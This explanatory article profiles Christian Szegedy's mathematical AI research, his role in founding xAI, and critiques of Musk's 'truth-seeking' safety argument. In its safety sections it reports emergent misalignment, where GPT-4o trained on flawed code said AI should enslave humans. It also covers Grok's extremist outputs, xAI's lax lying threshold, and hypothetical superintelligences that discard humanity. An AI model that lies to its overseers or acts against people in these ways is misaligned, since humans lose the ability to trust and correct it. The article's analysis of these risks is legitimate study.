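# Christian Szegedy at xAI: co-founding, public statements and departure

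## Who Szegedy is and how he came to co-found xAI

Christian Szegedy is a mathematician and machine-learning researcher who joined the founding team of xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, after nearly 13 years at Google. Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated the company in Nevada in March 2023, according to *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023). Musk announced it on 12 July 2023. Szegedy left in February 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

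Szegedy probably now works at Math, Inc., a company that builds AI to write machine-checked proofs. The notes to a podcast episode of 4 May 2026, The Information Bottleneck's *Inside xAI, and the Bet on AI Math* (2026), describe him as "now at Math Inc". An undated web page, AletheAI's *Leadership*, lists him as co-founder and chief executive of AletheAI, a company for AI in mathematics and science, alongside the physicist Michael R. Douglas, but no dated source repeats this.

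### From image recognition to theorem proving

Szegedy earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of Bonn and worked on chip design before he moved to computer vision. He became known for three results from his vision work at Google.

Inception is a design for image-recognition networks. An Inception module runs filters of several sizes over the same input and joins their outputs, so one layer can detect both fine detail and larger shapes. Szegedy and eight co-authors described the first version, GoogLeNet, which had 22 layers and won the 2014 ImageNet image-recognition contest.

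He and his Google colleague Sergey Ioffe devised batch normalization, which makes neural networks easier to train. A network learns from examples in small batches, and as its early layers change, the numbers that reach the later layers drift. The method subtracts the batch mean μ from each such number x, divides by the batch standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β: y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β. This keeps the numbers in a steadier range, so training can take larger steps and finish sooner.

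The discovery of adversarial examples exposed a weakness in these same networks. When a network correctly labels a photograph as a dog, a researcher can compute how each pixel affects the score for "truck" and then shift the pixels, by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network labels the photograph a truck. Testing a network's accuracy on ordinary images doesn't reveal this weakness, even when the accuracy is high.

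In 2016 Szegedy turned to automated reasoning. With François Chollet, Geoffrey Irving, Josef Urban and others he wrote DeepMath, a paper on premise selection, the task of picking from a large library of known theorems the few needed to prove a given statement. A short podcast profile, TWIML AI's *Christian Szegedy*, describes DeepMath as the first demonstration that large neural networks are useful for theorem proving at scale. By 2019 Szegedy and his Google colleagues had also built HOList, an environment for training AI systems to find proofs. Semafor, reporting on xAI's launch, described the Google project he led as an attempt to create an "automated mathematician".

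### Formal proof, Lean and autoformalization

A formal proof is a proof in a precise logical language, so that a computer can check every step. People write and check such proofs in a program called a proof assistant, and Lean is a widely used one. Take the statement "the sum of two even numbers is even". In ordinary mathematics the proof is a single line: if m = a + a and n = b + b, then m + n = (a + b) + (a + b). In Lean the statement and its proof look like this:

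```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ)
    (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state the theorem. They introduce m and n as integers, give the names hm and hn to the assumptions that each is even, and put the claim after the last colon. Lean's mathematical library defines an even number as one that equals r + r for some r. The two "obtain" lines use that definition to extract a and b. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and "omega", a built-in procedure for integer arithmetic, does the arithmetic.

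Whatever commands the user types, the proof comes down to elementary inference steps, which a small core program called the kernel checks. Szegedy (2019), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, explained that as long as the kernel stays small and unchanged, people can add any amount of automation on top of it without endangering correctness. An AI can therefore write the proof without anyone having to trust the AI. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its human reader thinks it means. If someone had defined "Even" wrongly, Lean would accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

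Formal proofs take a lot of work to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took more than 20 person-years. Autoformalization uses AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into formal statements and proofs. Szegedy saw it as the only realistic way to get most of mathematics into a form that computers can check.

### The case for mathematics as a route to general AI

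Szegedy's aims for autoformalization went beyond mathematics. In the 2019 draft he predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, and argued that the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician first. He took a broad view of mathematics, in which anything that can be specified exactly, whether a computer program, a chip or a physical model, is open to mathematical reasoning. He therefore thought that a system able to learn to reason in virtually any area of mathematics would be convincing evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

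Szegedy gave three reasons why such a system should read human language rather than only prove formal theorems. There are too few formal statements to train and test it on. If it invented its own definitions, it would produce an "alien mathematics" that people could hardly decipher. And people would have to formalize each new field of application by hand first. To explore by itself, the system would need some measure of which theorems are interesting, and nobody knows how to define one. That leaves the existing mathematical literature, nearly all of it in ordinary prose. He expected reading and reasoning to improve each other, because a better reasoner can fill larger gaps in an informal argument and a better translator supplies more statements to reason about.

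He acknowledged that the loop could fail in several ways. The first translator might be too weak to start it. Bad translations might pass the filter and become training data for worse ones. The system might accumulate false statements that it can never prove, or master one field but fail to move on to the next. The main claim is also more cautious in the abstract of the published version, Szegedy (2020), which has "a promising path" where the draft's had "the most promising path".

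Michael Harris, a mathematician at Columbia University, objected to another of Szegedy's forecasts, of "a human level mathematical reasoning engine in the next decade". In *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, published in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, Harris wondered whether there is exactly one human level, and he subtitled the first part "which humans?" The 2019 draft has a partial answer, since its standard is the best people in the world in most established domains of mathematics. It is harder to settle whether such a system could go from mathematics to everything else. Szegedy expected it to handle any science that people had formalized precisely, but much of what people reason about has never been formalized that way.

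### The 2022 experiment

At Google, Szegedy wrote a paper with six co-authors, including Yuhuai "Tony" Wu, who would join xAI with him. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gave evidence that language models could do the translating. It tested OpenAI's Codex and Google's PaLM without any special training for the task. Each prompt contained a few problems in English with their formal versions, followed by a new problem for the model to translate into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant.

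One test problem, from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to prove that no function f on the non-negative integers satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex produced a theorem that assumes such a function and concludes "False", which correctly expresses that none exists. On a problem about a "linear function", it made up a term that Isabelle does not have, but it got the problem right once the prompt included a related example.

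The team then checked 150 of Codex's translations by hand and found 38 of them perfect, or 25.3%. Codex did best on number theory, with 17 out of 50, and worst on intermediate algebra, with 8 out of 50. Most failures came from a mismatch between informal and formal definitions. For instance, Codex often failed to connect the phrase "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's function for a maximum.

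A second experiment used the translations as practice material:

1. Codex translated 3,908 competition problems, and 3,363 of the results were valid Isabelle syntax.
2. An existing neural theorem prover tried to prove these and succeeded on 782.
3. The team trained the prover on the proofs it had found and let it try again, and this time it proved 1,011.
4. They trained it once more on the enlarged set.

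The prover's success rate on the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems formalized by hand, rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after the first round and 35.2% after the second. The best earlier system had reached 29.6%.

This worked even though only about a quarter of the translations in the hand-checked sample were perfect, because a mistranslated problem can still be a true theorem, and the proof assistant guarantees that any proof it accepts is a correct proof of the statement as written. That is good enough for training a prover, but not for checking somebody's paper, where the statement has to be the right one. The experiment covered only the statements of theorems and left the translation of whole proofs and theories for later.

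The numbers are now out of date. In slides from February 2026, Topos Institute (2026) described "amazing progress toward autoformalization in 2025" and included Math, Inc. among the companies in the field. The first of the four remaining challenges it listed is still whether the formal version is the same as the original.

### Musk's offers

Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk offered recruits equity in the company, which he valued at $20 billion before it launched. At that valuation, each 1% in stock options was like a $200 million signing bonus. But Musk set the valuation himself, and an option pays only the amount by which the share price exceeds the price fixed in the option, which Semafor did not report. The $200 million figure is therefore better evidence of how Musk pitched the company than of what anyone was paid. No published report gives the terms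 that Szegedy accepted. Harris asked his newsletter's readers to disclose the starting salaries Musk was offering and promised them anonymity.

Money was probably not the only attraction. According to Semafor, a number of the recruits were excited about building an AI that could reason about the hardest problems in mathematics. Wu had earlier told *The New York Times* that he wanted to "solve mathematics" with machine learning, and Greg Yang, another mathematician on the team, invited interested mathematicians and theorists on Twitter to write to him. The obstacle, which Szegedy had described in 2019, was the shortage of formalized mathematics. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, estimated that there were around 10 million lines of it, compared with the trillions of lines of human language used to train ChatGPT. Semafor suggested that xAI could build its own database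 of formal mathematics or contribute to Lean.

### The founding team

xAI's website listed twelve men on 12 July 2023. LatestLY gave the names of the eleven besides Musk. Szegedy, Wu, Zihang Dai, Toby Pohlen and Manuel Kroiss had all worked at Google or its laboratory DeepMind, and Igor Babuschkin at both DeepMind and OpenAI. Jimmy Ba and Guodong Zhang came from the University of Toronto, Yang from Microsoft Research, Kyle Kosic from OpenAI and Ross Nordeen from Tesla.

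In its announcement xAI (2023) gave the company's goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe", and set out fifteen methods and systems to which members of the team had contributed. Szegedy had a hand in five:

- Inception
- batch normalization
- the discovery of adversarial examples
- autoformalization
- the Memorizing Transformer, a language model that can look up earlier text in an external memory

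He shared the last two with Wu. The rest of the list was his colleagues' work. Ba, for example, co-wrote the paper on Adam, a training method, and Metz and McBride described that paper as the most cited in AI. Szegedy's five items made up a third of the list, a large share for one person out of twelve, which suggests why Musk would have wanted him. All five were joint work, though, mostly with people who did not come to xAI.

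The term "co-founder" applies only loosely to these people. Musk and Birchall had incorporated the company four months before the website appeared, and Birchall is not among the twelve. The announcement referred only to a "team" led by Musk. In a list of xAI's leading people that November, Fortune (2023) described Musk as "CEO and founder" and Szegedy as "AI researcher and cofounder". The title shows that Szegedy was there at the public start, but it does not establish that he helped to set up the legal entity, or how much of it he owned.

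The press also counts the co-founders in two ways. Metz and McBride counted twelve men, including Musk, while SmartCompany (2023) wrote of a team of eleven. When Fortune reported in February 2026 that six of the original twelve had left, Musk was one of the six who remained. A month later, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) left him out of its count, so three remained if he is included.

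## xAI's aim to understand the universe and its argument for safety

On Friday 14 July 2023, two days after the announcement, Musk and the founding team presented the company in a nearly two-hour live audio talk on Twitter Spaces. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, quoted Musk as saying that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Musk argued that a curious AI would want to keep humanity, that truth, unlike a moral code, has no opposite for an AI to switch to, and that an AI that has to lie is dangerous.

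### What the mission means

Some people had found the aim of understanding the universe vague. Musk answered that it is the whole purpose of physics, and he named open questions: dark energy, the nature of gravity, and why nobody has found a trace of aliens in a universe almost 14 billion years old. Team members added that in the short run the company would do ordinary deep learning while studying why neural networks behave as they do. They said it would also release tools to help the public understand the world. xAI has since described its work as building AI to accelerate scientific discovery, an aim that is easier to judge than understanding the universe.

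Musk used "truth-seeking" to mean that the AI should try to bring its beliefs closer to the truth, even if they never match it completely. A language model learns which word is likely to come next in its training text, so a chatbot trained when nearly everyone thought that the Sun went round the Earth would have repeated that error.

Musk gave no formula for the error, but forecasters use one that fits. If an AI gives a statement a probability p, and t is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, the error is (p − t)². An AI that is 90% sure of a false statement has an error of 0.81, and one that gives the same statement a probability of 10% has an error of 0.01.

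### Would a curious AI keep humanity?

The curiosity argument has four steps:

1. A superintelligence that seeks the truth about the universe will be curious about what is in it.
2. Humanity is more interesting than its absence.
3. A curious superintelligence will keep what interests it.
4. It will therefore keep humanity.

Musk spent most of his time on step 2. He said that to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting. Although he is a great fan of Mars, he said it is much less interesting than an Earth with people on it.

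Step 1 conflates having accurate beliefs with wanting to learn more. An AI can be accurate without wanting to learn, as a good weather model is. An AI that wants to know everything might simplify the world so that there is less to know. The writer Scott Alexander raised this possibility three days after the talk, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He imagined an AI that wants to know about every atom in the solar system. In training it uncovers Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune, but once it is powerful enough it destroys the solar system, because it can be certain of every fact about an empty one.

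Step 2 depends on how the AI measures interest. Alexander pointed out that random noise scores higher than people on some formal measures of complexity. Text is a simple example. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English prose carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because a reader can guess much of what comes next. A letter drawn at random from 26 carries log₂ 26 bits, or about 4.7, so an AI that ranked pages by information alone would put a page of random letters above a page from a novel.

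Step 3 is the weakest, because people often study interesting things without protecting them. Alexander noted that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might lose interest once it had learned enough, or scan everybody and run simulations that use fewer resources instead. Shin was reminded of "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills all but five people, whom it keeps to torture.

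Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence would kill everyone, make the same objection on grounds of efficiency. In the book's online supplement, under *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. This applies even if the AI is as curious as Musk intended. His comparison with Mars does not answer the objection, because a superintelligence could rebuild either planet into whatever taught it most, rather than having to choose between Earth and Mars as they are.

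In remarks that Alexander quotes, Musk called the idea "the best thing I can come up with" for safety, and better than trying to program morality. The case for it therefore depends on how bad that alternative is.

### Is truth harder to invert than morality?

Musk had two objections to programming a moral code into an AI. Someone has to decide whose morality to use, and a code that defines good behavior also defines its opposite, so a small change could make the AI behave in the opposite way. He called this second objection the Waluigi problem, after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's Super Mario games. Cleo Nardo had popularized the name in an essay on the forum LessWrong that March. Musk said physics has no opposite, so an AI that sticks to reality cannot be reversed in this way.

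The argument goes wrong because a sign change can reverse the aim of being accurate just as it can reverse a moral aim. Suppose an AI stores its moral aim as a list of numbers v, describes each possible action by another list x, and picks the action with the highest product v · x. Changing the sign of v makes the AI pick the action with the lowest v · x, which is the worst one. The same change turns an AI that minimizes the error (p − t)² into one that maximizes it, even though physics stays the same. Alexander made this point with an AI that prefers dull moon rocks to people and sterilizes the Earth to make room for moon dust.

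Accurate beliefs also don't determine an AI's goals. A doctor and a poisoner can agree on the lethal dose of a drug and use that knowledge for different ends. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the more general orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, improving an AI's grasp of reality makes it better at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

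Alexander also doubted that the Waluigi effect was common. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism, and he had never seen it switch to endorsing Nazism. Later evidence is more favorable to Musk. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. When they asked it about unrelated matters, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. Narrow training can evidently change a model's behavior far more widely than its makers intended, but that is also a risk for a truth-seeking AI.

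### HAL 9000 and the danger of lying

Musk cited HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of a spaceship's crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a warning against forcing an AI to lie. In his telling, HAL was ordered to take the crew to an alien monolith but not to tell them about it, and concluded that it should kill them and deliver the bodies. He argued that companies that train an AI to be politically correct are teaching it to say things it does not believe.

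Musk also concluded from HAL that people should not give an AI impossible objectives, and the story supports this lesson better. In his telling, HAL kills because its orders conflict. Many lies involve no such conflict, and a completely honest HAL that cared only about reaching the monolith might also have killed anyone who got in its way. An AI can also avoid giving offense without lying. It can decline to answer or, as Musk suggested for matters of opinion, say which answer follows from which belief.

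An honest AI is still worth wanting, because people supervise an AI partly by asking it what it is doing, and that stops working if it has learned to tell them what they like to hear. But honesty is different from truth-seeking. Honesty means saying what one believes, while truth-seeking means trying to believe what is true, so an AI can be honest and still be wrong about the world, or know a lot about the world and still lie.

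### Could anyone train such an AI?

Alexander also objected that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal. Developers reward some behavior and punish other behavior, but many different goals fit the same rewards. An AI that seems curious in every test might care only about things that already exist. It might then forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

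Every AI company has this problem, but Alexander thought that Musk's plan made it harder to solve. An AI that follows orders is useful for office work now, so its makers can find faults while the stakes are low. Its owner can also order it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. Musk would lose that control over an AI built for curiosity above all. Alexander sympathized with Musk's reluctance to impose one group's morality on an AI, but noted that Musk was still choosing the AI's goal and would be unable to change it later.

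When xAI launched the Grok 4 version of its chatbot in July 2025, Musk again called truth-seeking the most important thing for AI safety. But he also compared AI to a child genius and said its makers should instill good values in it, which is close to the task he had hoped to avoid in 2023.

### Regulation, off switches and an outside adviser

Musk's other proposals in 2023 were more conventional. In remarks that Alexander quotes, he said he would have paused work on superintelligence if he could, but he did not think a pause was realistic. He believed AGI was coming anyway, so he preferred to take part rather than watch, and he wanted several competing companies rather than a single dominant one. In August 2026 he was still arguing for building powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, called his reason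 "completely incomprehensible".

Musk also wanted a regulator, which he compared to a referee. It would study the field, propose rules, and then give companies time to comply with those that all or most parties accepted. He expected AGI in about 2029 and thought a delay of six to twelve months was worthwhile if safety required it. He had learned at Tesla and SpaceX that regulators seldom point out the specific fix, but that having to justify a design to them makes a company think harder about it.

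Musk wanted Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, to have a shutdown mechanism built into its hardware, which no update from the internet could change. He did not explain why a robot needs a guaranteed way to stop it when curiosity would be enough to keep a superintelligence safe.

One team member said that engineers probably cannot build a safe rocket without understanding how it works, and that xAI would take the same approach to AI. This is a sounder basis for safety than the curiosity argument, because if engineers could see what goes on inside a model, they could check its goals instead of guessing at them.

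In its launch announcement, xAI also named an outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That May, the center had published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. xAI did not describe his duties, and his being listed as an adviser is not evidence that he agreed with Musk's theory.

### The Riemann hypothesis as a test for AGI

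Musk said in the talk that no AI should be called AGI until it has solved at least one fundamental question, since people have solved many. He gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example and asked where the AI's solution was.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function. This function begins as the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. The hypothesis states that every s at which the function equals zero has real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions at negative even numbers. The zeros govern how far the count of prime numbers strays from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate gives about 78,628, an error of 130. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis holds, the error for primes up to x is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every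 x from 2,657 upward. At one million, that limit is about 550.

By August 2026, an unreleased research version of Anthropic's model Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a longstanding lower bound for the share of zeros that obey it, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

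A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to make sure that it proved the right theorem, which Lean's kernel cannot check. They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

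How far this meets Musk's test depends partly on who did the work. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and did not mention Claude. Alpöge gave Claude much of the credit in a note that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous case, and then "Claude began to leave me in awe". An AI had arguably passed the test two months earlier. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that in September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. That problem is also closer to physics than the Riemann hypothesis is.

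Musk treated the Riemann proof as evidence that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as he posted on 22 November (quoted in GeenStijl's *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé*, 2026). His test does not support that conclusion, because it is only a condition that any AGI must meet, and a system can meet it without matching people at most intellectual work. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expected the methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Answers about dark energy and the missing aliens are harder to test, because no proof checker can confirm them.

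The proof also neither strengthens nor weakens the curiosity argument, since it is evidence of an AI's abilities, not its goals. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to the news with alarm. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026).

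### xAI's later safety record

xAI published a draft risk management framework in February 2025, the month in which Szegedy left, and a full version that August. The August version included a limit on lying. It relied on MASK, a test that the Center for AI Safety developed with the company Scale AI, which first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. xAI's standard for releasing a model was that it should lie less than half the time. That is a lax limit for a company whose founder had warned against teaching an AI to lie. Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, called the document a "no good very bad framework".

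Grok's best-known failures also came after Szegedy's departure. In May 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. In July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and said Grok had echoed users' extremist posts because of instructions that included not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Later that month users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In January 2026 regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations after people used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images.

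## What Szegedy said and did while at xAI

Szegedy spoke only briefly in the launch talk of 14 July 2023. He had swapped speaking slots with Wu because he wanted to talk about the role of mathematics in understanding the universe. According to an automatic transcript on Readwise, he had worked for seven years on an AI "as good in mathematics as any human", which puts the start in 2016, the year DeepMath appeared.

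Szegedy called mathematics the language of pure logic. He said an AI that could reason in it at a high level would show that it was "really understanding things" and not just imitating people. He thought the same ability would help with programming and physics in the long run, so he considered it crucial for xAI's first steps toward understanding the universe.

The argument has some force because long proofs are hard to fake. Suppose an AI picks each step because it resembles steps in its training text, and 99% of its steps are right. If the errors are independent, it gets a 100-step proof entirely right about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 500-step proof less than 1% of the time. By contrast, an essay can still be good if five of its 500 sentences are weak. But an AI can also memorize a published proof, so the test works only on new problems.

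Wu spoke next and said he and Szegedy had become close friends over their shared aim. He mentioned two Google projects, autoformalization and Minerva, a language model that scored above the average high-school student in mathematics exams. He said that at xAI they were pursuing "almost a hybrid approach" of the two. He gave no details, but the natural way to combine them is for a model to write a solution in ordinary prose and translate it into formal language, which a proof assistant then checks. Yang also wanted an AI at least as good as he was at creating new mathematics.

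In his introduction, Szegedy talked about what AI could do, and he neither endorsed nor disputed Musk's claim that a curious AI would be safe. Kosic was the team member who named a danger in his introduction. He thought the biggest risk was that a few companies would monopolize AI, and that competition was the way to prevent it.

### Starting where a computer can check the answer

Later in the talk, a listener asked whether xAI could use Twitter's data to catch a chatbot's false statements. A team member, probably Igor Babuschkin, answered that Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading posts, would be good training material for a model that verifies facts. He doubted this would be enough, because language models were unreliable and made things up. xAI had therefore brought in people who knew about reasoning, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof.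 Once that worked, the company would try to extend it to "more fuzzier areas", where there is no mathematical truth to check against.

Musk had described a similar idea, using Go as an example. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned from human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1, and a successor that learned only by playing against itself then beat AlphaGo 100–0. (Musk called the successor AlphaZero, but it was AlphaGo Zero.) He concluded that the path to AGI was probably an AI that produces and assesses its own training material.

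Self-assessment works in Go because the rules determine who has won. In mathematics, a proof assistant can determine whether a proof is correct, as it did in Szegedy and Wu's 2022 experiment.

Moving to less exact fields is the hard part. No program can mark an answer about whether a new law reduced poverty, for example, so a person or another model has to do it. Training then rewards whatever convinces the marker, which may not be true. The plan therefore depends on careful habits carrying over from proofs to questions that can't be settled by proof, and nobody in the talk explained why they would. Almost three years later, The Information Bottleneck was still discussing with Szegedy whether verification can generalize.

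### Does solving problems show understanding?

In 2026, AI began to solve famous mathematical problems, which put Szegedy's argument to the test. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that language models could now solve major open problems. But they called solving "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding, and warned that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could destroy fertile ground for new ideas.

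In their account, solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed.

The medallists were writing about human understanding, while Szegedy's claim was about the machine's. They did not deny that an AI can have ideas, and even wrote of "AI-conceived ideas" that need mathematicians to develop them. Their argument still weakens his, because a solution was a sign of insight when insight was the only way to reach one, and an AI may have other ways.

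One such case is the Jacobian conjecture. In July 2026, Alpöge published a counterexample that he had found with Claude. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. In one dimension, a polynomial whose slope is −2 everywhere must be a straight line, f(x) = −2x + c, which never sends two different inputs to the same output. In higher dimensions, the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope. The conjecture stated that if this determinant is constant and not zero, the map can be reversed, so no two points can land in the same place. In Alpöge's example, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but three different points land in the same place, as Fortune (2026) reported.

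Anyone who knows some algebra can check this by computing the determinant and substituting the three points, but the check does not explain why the conjecture fails. Akhil Mathew, the University of Chicago mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune that current AI gives the "how" without the "why". Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was more impressed, and thought the result showed that language models have the potential to become the "supermathematician" Szegedy had predicted.

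A counterexample is weak evidence for Szegedy's claim, since a person or a program can find one without a theory of why it exists. A long proof that introduces new concepts is stronger evidence. An AI that could explain which of the proof's assumptions matter and apply its main idea to a different problem would be even stronger evidence.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) collects replies to the medallists from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich. Nguyen argued that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. If that is acceptable for human proofs, he argued, it is hard to reject a machine's proof because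 nobody has absorbed it yet. Doğan agreed with the medallists that understanding is the point, but noted that universities have long rewarded people for how many papers they produce. He also questioned the assumption that AI would become extremely good at proving theorems but stay limited in other ways.

Szegedy gave his view in an essay on X that autumn, which the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 described in *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判* (2026). He compared pure mathematicians to explorers who climb mountains in a jungle without maps, and AI to an airplane that can land on rocks nobody has climbed. He wrote that the rocks, which stand for conjectures, are often not very interesting in themselves but are good places to test climbing tools. This is close to what the medallists meant by a proxy.

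He disagreed with them about what comes next. He wrote that people who say AI cannot pose conjectures, build theories or explain things were describing the models of the previous spring. He expected mathematicians to choose what is worth exploring, direct the AI systems and tell the world what they find, and he admitted that many would feel this as a demotion. His 2023 claim is most plausible if "high-level" mathematics includes building theories and explaining them. An AI that does all of it probably does understand mathematics in any sense that matters in practice, but solving a list of famous problems would not be enough to show that.

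### The bet with François Chollet

In 2019 Szegedy expected a superhuman mathematician by 2029. In 2024, while at xAI, he moved the date up to 2026. Gary Marcus, a prominent skeptic of current AI, replied that he was less optimistic.

That February, on X, Szegedy discussed a bet with several people, including François Chollet, his co-author on DeepMath and the creator of Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks. According to 新智元, Szegedy's side of the bet was that a superhuman AI mathematician would appear before June 2026. The Information Bottleneck gives the looser "by 2026". Neither account names a stake, a judge or a test for "superhuman", and 新智元 describes the two men as discussing a bet, not making one.

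The best result in Szegedy's favor before the deadline came in mid-May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem people had worked on for 80 years. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for large n the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n¹·⁰¹ or any other fixed power above 1. The model showed that for some arrangements the number of pairs grows faster than he conjectured.

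Larger results came after the deadline. OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, after 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours, according to 新智元. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone and noted that OpenAI's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) counted it among several AI-assisted results within ten days.

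Who won the bet depends on the standard used. If solving one problem that had defeated the experts is enough, Szegedy won about two weeks before the deadline. But his own standard in 2019 was the best people in most established domains of mathematics, and a single result in geometry does not meet it. As late as August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". The autumn results made that judgment out of date, but they came after the bet's deadline.

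Szegedy's own remarks also suggest that his forecast had not quite come true in time. In the May 2026 podcast, just after the bet, he and the hosts discussed the continuing need for better verification and a much larger library of formal mathematics. In his autumn essay he compared the state of AI in mathematics to the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted 12 seconds and covered less than the wingspan of a large airliner. He would be unlikely to describe a superhuman mathematician that way. He probably lost on the exact date, but he was wrong by months, and his 2024 forecast was much better than his 2019 one.

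Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, made a comparable bet. In March 2025 he mocked predictions that AI would soon do everything better than people, and the discussion led to a wager on whether AI could write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. By August 2026 he had publicly conceded, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. His bet was easier to settle because mathematicians regularly judge papers for journals but have no such procedure for declaring a mathematician superhuman.

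### Code reasoning on Grok 3

Szegedy left xAI in February 2025, the month it released Grok 3. Morph Labs, which he joined next as chief scientist, announced him as the former lead for code reasoning on Grok 3. The company had a reason to make his last job sound important, so the announcement is better evidence that he worked on code reasoning than that he led it.

A model that reasons about code has to predict what a program will do, find its mistakes and write new programs that do what the user asks. Szegedy had said at the launch that mathematical reasoning would help with programming, so the work suited him. Programming also fits the plan to begin with answers that a computer can check, since it can run a program on test cases and compare the results with the correct answers.

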